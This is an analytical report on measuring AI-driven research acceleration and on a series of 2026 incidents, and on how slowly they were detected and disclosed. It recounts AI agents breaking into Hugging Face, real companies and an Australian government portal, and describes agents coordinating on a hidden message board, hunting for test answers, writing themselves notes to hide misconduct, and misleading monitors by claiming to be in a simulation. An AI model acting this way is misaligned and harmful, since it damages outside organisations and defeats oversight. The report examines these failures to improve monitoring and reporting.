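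Automation can even rise without any gain in speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the gain from speeding up the others. In this invented research project, the figures are days of work:

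| Stage | People only | AI writes the code | AI also does most of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing the study | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing code | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewing code | 10 | 46 | 8 |
| Running experiments | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 62 |

In the second case, AI does work that used to make up 40% of the project, but the project takes just as long. In the third, research goes 1.6 times as fast. It would go twice as fast only if coding and review took no time.

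AI can also add to research effort without speeding up progress, because the problems get harder. If steady progress requires research effort to triple every year, a company could hire fewer people, use AI for the rest of the effort and progress at the same pace.

The doubling threshold is closer than the index to what people fear, but it is much harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast the efficiency of the whole development process is growing, including one of 3.5-fold a year and another of 10-fold. Efficiency doubles 1.8 times as fast under the second estimate as under the first. Outsiders' estimates of the normal pace therefore differ by almost as much as the change that is supposed to set off the alarm.

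Attributing a change to AI is even harder. Todd reviewed the evidence in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought Claude Mythos might be strong because of an unusually large increase in computing power for training, and concluded that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun.

Confirming that a doubling in the pace of progress is sustained also takes time. If a company waits six months to be sure, a year's worth of progress at the old pace will have occurred. An alarm based on a sustained doubling should still go off earlier than one that waits for full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

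### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

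The company's data show that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This figure measures running time, so a day an agent spends on a failed experiment counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure does not indicate how many researchers the agents could replace.

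OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a known outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of all tasks in that range, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. Agents that need help can still save people time, such as when a two-minute correction rescues six hours of work.

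Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results as showing no growth in its agents' 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. This is compatible with rising success rates. Success on six-hour tasks could rise from 30% to 50%, for example, while the much shorter task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time stayed the same. The rising success rate may matter more for research as a whole than the flat horizon, because researchers can run several attempts and keep the best.

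OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures, as the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced.

### An independent test with two rejections

In the best independent test, AI also failed at planning and judgement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for analysing tables can handle.

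An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use, separate credits for computing and full access to the web. The answers were not online, so the agent could not look them up. The original authors graded its two papers as if they were conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave them a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But they gave up on good ideas too soon, after small and badly designed tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Their own automated reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts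 later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures. That makes it less likely that one model or its tools caused them. But two questions are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own preferred answers, knew that an AI had written the papers. Stronger models have also come out since.

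It is unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Much of the work in AI companies is improving a number that a computer can check, such as the speed of a training run, and agents already beat human experts at some of these tasks. There is also some evidence that their judgement is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But choosing a good next step in someone else's project is easier than directing a project for a week, so this result does not contradict the two rejections.

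### Code, computing power, surveys and experiments

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest of the other measures to collect, since every company has it in its code repository. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures show how quickly agents spread, but they don't measure how useful the code is. The share can also rise by at most a quarter of its current value, so it will be of little use for tracking later changes. Accounts of the current share differ too. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure than Anthropic's post.

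The computing power a company gives to research agents is a better guide to how much it values AI labour, because it could use the same chips for experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Growth from 0.01% to 1% would also be 100-fold, so the increase alone does not show how large the share became. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running models for research. The companies have these records, while a cloud provider might see total use but not its purpose.

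A regulator who tracked only one type of model could also mistake a shift in research for a sharp slowdown. After OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August because of their hacking ability, the computing power it used for training work on them fell by a further 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models.

Staff surveys are quick and cover work that logs miss, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR cited its research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Companies can survey their own staff at any time, but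 outsiders usually see only a summary of the results.

To avoid the problem of self-assessment, a company could run an experiment that randomly assigns tasks to researchers with an older or a newer model and compares how long the tasks take. This would come closest to measuring the gain per capability point on which the feedback loop depends. But faster tasks may not mean faster progress, for the reasons in the table of project days, and a trial that takes several months may test a model that staff no longer use. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power to show whether one can replace the other. As a cheaper substitute, they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Only the companies can run such experiments on their own research, and the results would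 be convincing only if the companies let someone else check the design.

### Reporting the figures to governments

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly for the public, governments and researchers, and argues that other companies could do the same.

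Cunningham and colleagues are more specific about what companies should share. They prioritize the growth of algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is divided among people, data and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. These figures would be more useful to a government than another index of automation because they would help show whether the feedback loop is getting stronger.

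Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this information secret. A detailed account of which methods work best could speed up their competitors, which would undermine the purpose of disclosure. Confidential reports to a government body such as AISI would reduce that problem, but the public would then depend on the government's summary. The lack of a common method is a weaker reason not to report, because each company could keep its own method fixed and a regulator could follow the trend within each company without comparing levels between them.

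Political resistance is stronger in the United States. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace development safely on their own.

A high automation score may impress investors today, but if it could lead to restrictions, a company would have reason to grade more tasks as AL3. Access to the underlying records would therefore matter more than the score. Frequent reporting would also matter, because a government that had received Anthropic's index only in February and August would have learned of the entire rise at once.

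## The Hugging Face intrusion and the incidents found after it

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had records of the agents' work but did not connect the agents with the break-in until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, shut the agents out and told the public.

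### What each company could see

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They worked in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. They went after Hugging Face because they expected to find answers to the test there. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) make it possible to reconstruct who knew what:

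| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team notices an agent using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet without permission | – |
| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious scanning; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | – |
| 5 July | Investigators find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline | – |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | – |
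| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the attack | Agents enter its production systems over a weekend |
| By 16 July | – | Software flags the intrusion; the company publishes an account without knowing whose agents they were |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | – |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual account activity on its own systems | – |
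| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored online | Replies that it has already replaced two of them and has come across an OpenAI server's name in its own investigation |

Hugging Face noticed first mainly because hacking was abnormal on its systems. At OpenAI, the agents were supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking was weak evidence of a problem. The staff who investigated on 27 June correctly identified the source but still advised that the run did not need to stop. An alarm for contact with outside websites would have been more useful than one for hacking, because an agent in a sealed sandbox should never reach an outside website, however much hacking its task involves.

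Each company also had evidence that the other lacked. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions but could not tell which model was behind them. OpenAI knew which models it was running, but much of the attack took place on other companies' services. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and was told they had already been revoked. OpenAI got that far partly by luck, because the activity behind the 19 July alert was aimed at its own systems and, by the company's account, had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

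Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the log in hours, when such work usually takes days. The investigation could easily have taken longer, because the commercial models the staff tried first refused to process the attackers' commands. Those models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

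Stopping the test on 27 June would have had little downside, so the cost-loss rule would have favoured it even if serious harm seemed unlikely. But stopping might only have postponed the attack. OpenAI stopped its hacking tests after the server failed in early July, and agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. The more serious failure was that information did not spread within the company. One team had seen the message board in May, and the responders of 27 June had also seen it, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand that agents were using it to work together.

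Hugging Face's post of 16 July gave OpenAI another chance to connect the intrusion to its own testing. The post described autonomous agents, apparently built on security-research software, that worked from a large number of short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI had been running a test of that kind. If it had checked its records against the post when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it might have found the connection three days sooner.

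OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility for the intrusion on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. METR and the research group Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day as the report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings of May and June, the decision to let the test continue and the discovery on 20 July, so the evidence on how well OpenAI monitored its agents comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

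### Anthropic searches its old records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin a review of its past tests two days later. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations. The earliest was in April.

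In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the supplier of the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

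Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. This suggests that Hugging Face, which had its own AI-assisted detection, was an unusually observant victim, and that a system relying on victims to report incidents would miss many of them.

The earlier search had also missed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic found it in August among additional test runs with internet access, which it came across while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and, in Anthropic's judgement, nothing else as serious.

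Finding all four again is a useful check, but Anthropic already knew how to recognise those cases. An AI that reads the records can also be misled by what a model wrote. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because, like the model, they accepted its repeated claim that it was in a simulation. The large search did catch that incident, but it could have missed others in which a model gave an equally convincing explanation.

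The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's view of the cause. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since Claude seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, after researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The new explanation came six weeks after the first, so an early disclosure can misidentify the cause of an incident even when it describes the events accurately.

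### Outsiders and later disclosures

Outsiders have continued to reveal incidents. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during an AISI test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a misconfigured connection cannot explain the actions. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that AISI recorded 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

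The largest outside claim comes from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and had disclosed only 27 of these cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The complaint mentions incidents involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, the German wiki DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI privately notified dozens of organisations and that most of these incidents had stayed out of the news, according to the business site Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and argues that every large developer faces the same risks. No court has yet tested the allegations.

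Anthropic disclosed a milder group of incidents on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. According to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*, Claude had also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, but they were never processed.

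Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, during an automated test on randomly chosen websites. It filled in a form about an unsolved murder and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. A spam filter stopped the message before it reached an investigator. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police still called the delay in telling them "unacceptable". Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, but it had not known about the tip for the first 72 of those days. A strict deadline for notifying victims could therefore have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

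OpenAI has published its findings in batches. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under its new disclosure policy. A month later the company added four incidents that involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these critical but took months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). On 18 November it reported a near miss from a few weeks earlier, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

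### When the incidents happened and when the public learned of them

Enough dates are public for eleven of these incidents to compare when they happened with when they became known (all dates are in 2026):

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Public | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic, preparing records for METR |
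| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, look-back review |
| OpenAI model uses other people's access keys | 15 May | 25 May | By 17 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | 26 May | About 26 May | By 26 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal server | 26 June | 5 July | By 26 August | OpenAI |
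| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI model writes itself instructions to ignore its developers | 18 July | 9 August | By 17 September | OpenAI |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent escapes during training | 20 September | By 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI |

The dates for two of the OpenAI incidents (the access keys and the self-written instructions) come from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

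At least five of the eleven incidents had happened by the end of June, but the public knew of none of them then, and later news reports gave the impression of a sudden outbreak in the summer and autumn. The public learned of four incidents in September, only one of which had happened that month. The OECD database entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, although the break-ins happened between April and July and Anthropic announced them in July. Counting incidents by entry date would therefore put these break-ins in the wrong season.

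The same delays make recent months look too quiet. Of the incidents that certainly took place in July, the public knew of one by the end of July, one by the end of August, two by the end of September and three by the end of October. A reporting triangle corrects for this pattern in an epidemic. The table has no incidents for August. That month may have been calmer, since both companies had stopped their hacking tests in late July, or its incidents may not have become public yet.

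Half the delays between event and publication in the table were at least 83 days. If later incidents follow the same pattern, then at the start of December the public knew of fewer than half of those that had happened since early September. This estimate is rough. Delays may have shortened, because OpenAI's new policy encourages it to publish before it has established a cause. But the table cannot include recent incidents that are still undisclosed, so the typical delay may be longer than it appears. The escape of 20 September became public within five days, but other incidents from that month might still be undisclosed.

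The delays also have different causes. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January intrusion and then disclosed it within weeks, so better monitoring would have helped most. OpenAI discovered the use of other people's access keys after ten days but took nearly four months to disclose it, and only a quicker decision to disclose could have shortened that four-month delay.

### Rising danger or closer searching

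The computer scientist Stuart Russell sees the incidents as evidence that people are already losing control of AI systems. At a conference in November, he noted that OpenAI's agents had taken over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure and warned that something similar could happen in financial markets. The way the incidents changed gives his view some support. A single copy of Claude was working alone in January, whereas in July, according to California's complaint, about 1,200 agents shared a message board and some 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

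The attack also did not require an exceptionally large model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model mainly responsible as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was never meant for release, which supports the argument in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* that AI systems can threaten outsiders long before the public can use them.

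The case for blaming faulty tests is also strong. All four of Anthropic's intrusions happened in exercises from one supplier, where internet access had been left open by mistake, so they are closer to one repeated fault than to four independent warnings. ExploitGym contained tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, which gave persistent agents a reason to look for another way. When OpenAI later repeated that kind of test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. Companies found many of the older incidents only because they started looking after the Hugging Face intrusion.

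But a faulty test is dangerous only if the model can exploit it. Anthropic began testing Claude's hacking ability in February 2025, and the earliest intrusion it has found dates from January 2026. If its search covered 2025 equally well and the misconfigured exercises were not new, earlier models were probably less able or less inclined to break into real systems. The Hugging Face attack is even harder to blame on the test alone, because OpenAI had tried to seal the sandbox and its agents found flaws that nobody knew about.

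Counts of reported incidents are weak evidence on this question. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, the highest rate it has recorded. That was only 8% above the previous peak in March, and the period included the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which could have prompted others to report more. The totals also depend on what counts as an incident. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reported that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September, but these included failed attempts and tests designed to make models misbehave.

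A better measure would be the number of incidents per test run, published separately for each model and for each month in which incidents happened. This would show whether the risk per run was rising. Anthropic's first search found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000. Suppose a company found one intrusion in 10,000 runs in January and five in 100,000 runs in July. The count would have risen fivefold while the risk per run had halved. The count still matters, because people outside the company would have had five times as many intrusions to deal with.

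The search method also has to stay the same. A company could run its newest scanner over all its old records, using one definition of an incident throughout. Many new finds in the earlier months would suggest that the rise in recorded incidents came from closer searching. If those months stayed mostly empty, even after allowing for the number of runs, the danger would seem to have grown.

Repeating the same test on successive models removes differences in test set-up. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a capture-the-flag exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI monitored notes that models wrote to themselves during training and found instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct in 2.15% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra.

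On these measures newer models behave better, although they may also be better at recognising a test. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company reports that models with better test scores did tend to behave better in real use, so the improvement is probably at least partly real. It does not follow that the danger is falling, because

expected harm = opportunities to misbehave × chance of misbehaving each time × damage per case

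If the chance of misbehaviour at each opportunity fell from 80% to 30% while companies gave models three times as many opportunities, the number of harmful actions would still rise by an eighth. More capable models could also do more damage each time. The companies have published some figures for this chance, but very little about how the number of opportunities has changed.

Independent researchers could collect the missing figures if companies gave them the records. In November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo is allowed to study only models and training periods agreed in advance. Researchers would need to choose the periods themselves, including months in which the company believes nothing happened, to tell whether incidents are becoming more common or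 people are just searching for them more.

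## The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI found out in August, during a review of old test runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. In November, at a senator's request, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages about the case in parliament. These papers and OpenAI's statements make it possible to trace the warning from the company to the prime minister and find where it was delayed.

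### What the agent reached

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. The model had to answer research questions from published sources, including one about how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then tried the Medicare portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. When the portal blocked access to some information, the model found a way in, copied public and non-public files, and wrote its own files to an internal server.

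The intrusion did little harm. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, not individual medical records, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" (KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). The data have since become public, and the government has closed the portal. Under the OECD's narrower definition, the intrusion might count only as a hazard. It attracted so much attention because, as Marles said, it was the first known case of an AI agent entering an Australian government system without permission.

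OpenAI's review also found activity on three other government sites. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's account of each:

- **New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research:** the agent obtained settings and operating logs, but no individual crime records.
- **Victorian Department of Health:** agents retrieved settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
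- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare:** attempts to get around access controls failed, and the material that agents downloaded appears to have been public.

Four days before OpenAI published this account, Marles said the activity on these three sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That assessment now looks premature for at least the first two sites.

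### Ninety-seven days

| Australian date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address for security tip-offs from the public | 29 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia finds the email in its daily check of the inbox | 1 |
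| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and informs the national cyber security centre | 4 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and other national cyber and AI bodies have heard | 4 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 5 |

Other accounts give slightly different dates, mostly because of time zones. Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 June, the date in San Francisco, where it was late morning when the agent entered the portal. Infobae dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, probably for the same reason. Albanese made his announcement in New York on Wednesday 23 September, when it was already Thursday 24 September in Australia.

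KBIA dates the intrusion to 18 July, which is a month too late and probably a slip. If that date were right, OpenAI would have taken 25 days to notice the intrusion, not 54.

### The time at OpenAI

OpenAI had little reason to search its old records until 20 July, 31 days after the Medicare intrusion, when it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The review had to cover billions of runs, and it reached the Medicare case within 23 days. Without the Hugging Face attack, the intrusion might have stayed undiscovered for much longer. Services Australia had not noticed it either, so it could easily have gone unreported instead of being reported late.

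The next 29 days are harder to justify. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time. But the email OpenAI finally sent was still wrong about credentials, such as passwords and keys. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that the review had found no evidence of access to them, but the company's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency needs to know quickly if its credentials have been accessed, so that it can replace them. A short, provisional warning in mid-August would have been more useful than four weeks of checking, even if OpenAI had needed to correct it later.

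During those four weeks OpenAI also knew of a weakness in a government server that the server's owner did not know about. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said that the typical time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Those figures may exaggerate the risk here, since OpenAI had not published the weakness. But if OpenAI's agent could find a way in, an attacker with a similar model might have found it too.

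HeadTopics also reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the government received formal notice. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the intrusion for roughly three weeks.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and concedes that the company should have responded better. OpenAI says it has since cut off live internet access in these research environments, so models work from stored copies of web pages. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff for urgent review.

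Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave some evidence for this to a parliamentary committee in Sydney in October. According to Infobae, he claimed that the new monitoring had allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, detection and notification together had taken 83 days.

The improvement could be smaller than it sounds if the 48 hours began when the access was discovered rather than when it happened. OpenAI's review had already found the activity at the state's crime statistics bureau by mid-August. If Kwon meant that case, prompt notice would be little evidence of whether live monitoring works. If he meant a new case, the monitoring may have worked, but the measures meant to prevent such access had failed again.

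### The time inside the government

OpenAI's email arrived in the early hours of a Thursday and went unread for 35 and a half hours. Services Australia's security staff began to assess it on Friday afternoon, started testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday with help from specialists in simulated attacks. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that on the same day Services Australia informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency.

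The news took about four more days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Nearly half of the nine days between OpenAI's email and that point therefore passed after the agency had confirmed the weakness.

Services Australia's slowness is partly understandable. The email described a weakness in one server and no known loss of personal data, so the security team treated it as a technical fault to check and repair. For the prime minister, the important fact was that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to. A team that ranks reports by damage could easily miss this. The International Health Regulations address the same problem by having countries assess whether an event is unusual as well as whether it is serious. A similar rule could require agencies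 to inform national officials on the day they receive a credible report of an AI agent in their systems.

Services Australia had also been slow to give notice of its own data breaches, and the national auditor criticised it for this in 2025. A law that makes AI companies report faster would not make the agency give notice any sooner.

Officials needed part of the last five days before the public announcement to find out what had happened. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, but Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government was not confident that it understood the agent's actions until a technical briefing on 22 September. In the tabled messages, staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

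### Which remedy would shorten which delay

The 92 days before the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion can be divided into three parts. Suppose that live monitoring at OpenAI would have revealed the intrusion within a day, that a law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, and that a staffed government contact point would have passed the warning to national officials within a day:

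| Remedy | Days until OpenAI notices | Days until it notifies the agency | Days until the prime minister's office hears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 29 | 9 | 92 |
| Live monitoring at OpenAI | 1 | 29 | 9 | 39 |
| 72-hour reporting duty | 54 | 3 | 9 | 66 |
| Staffed contact point | 54 | 29 | 1 | 84 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Monitoring would have saved 53 days, twice as many as the reporting duty. As with Claude's false tip to the police, a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the longest delay, which comes before discovery. It could also discourage a company from searching its old records, since each incident it found would create an obligation and perhaps a penalty. The government would reduce that problem by offering some protection to companies that report on time, as HeadTopics says it is expected to do.

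The duty would also need a precise definition of discovery. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company could have argued that it was still establishing the facts in September. The 24-hour limit for notifying WHO has the same weakness. Starting the clock at the first internal record would leave less room for argument, though companies would have to send some warnings that turned out to be mistaken.

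The figure for the contact point is optimistic, because having someone read the inbox at all hours would have saved only the first day and a half. To save the rest, that person would also have needed the authority to alert national officials before the technical checks were complete. A separate address for AI developers might work better than round-the-clock monitoring of an inbox that anyone can write to. Only a few companies would use it, so a message there would deserve immediate attention.

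Better monitoring at Services Australia could have shortened both of the longer delays, because the agency would not have had to wait for the intruder's developer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had missed the breach. An agent downloading figures from a statistics portal may look much like a researcher's software, but one that writes files to the server should stand out. The agency could have closed the portal in June without knowing that the intruder was an AI agent.

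None of this would have made much difference to the harm in this case, but it would matter more if such intrusions were multiplying. If they had been doubling every month, there would have been more than eight times as many by the time the prime minister's office heard of the first one. With a delay of five days, there would have been about 12% more.

### The rapid review

Albanese ordered a rapid review of the incident in September. On 10 November his department published the review's 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted, but not the findings behind them. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell why Services Australia missed the intrusion or which delays the reviewers considered most serious.

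EconoTimes summarises the main recommendations:

- **Reporting:** the government should consider a mandatory duty, with a time limit, to report cyber incidents caused by AI agents and "misaligned" behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.
- **Criminal law:** officials should examine penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a possible new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.
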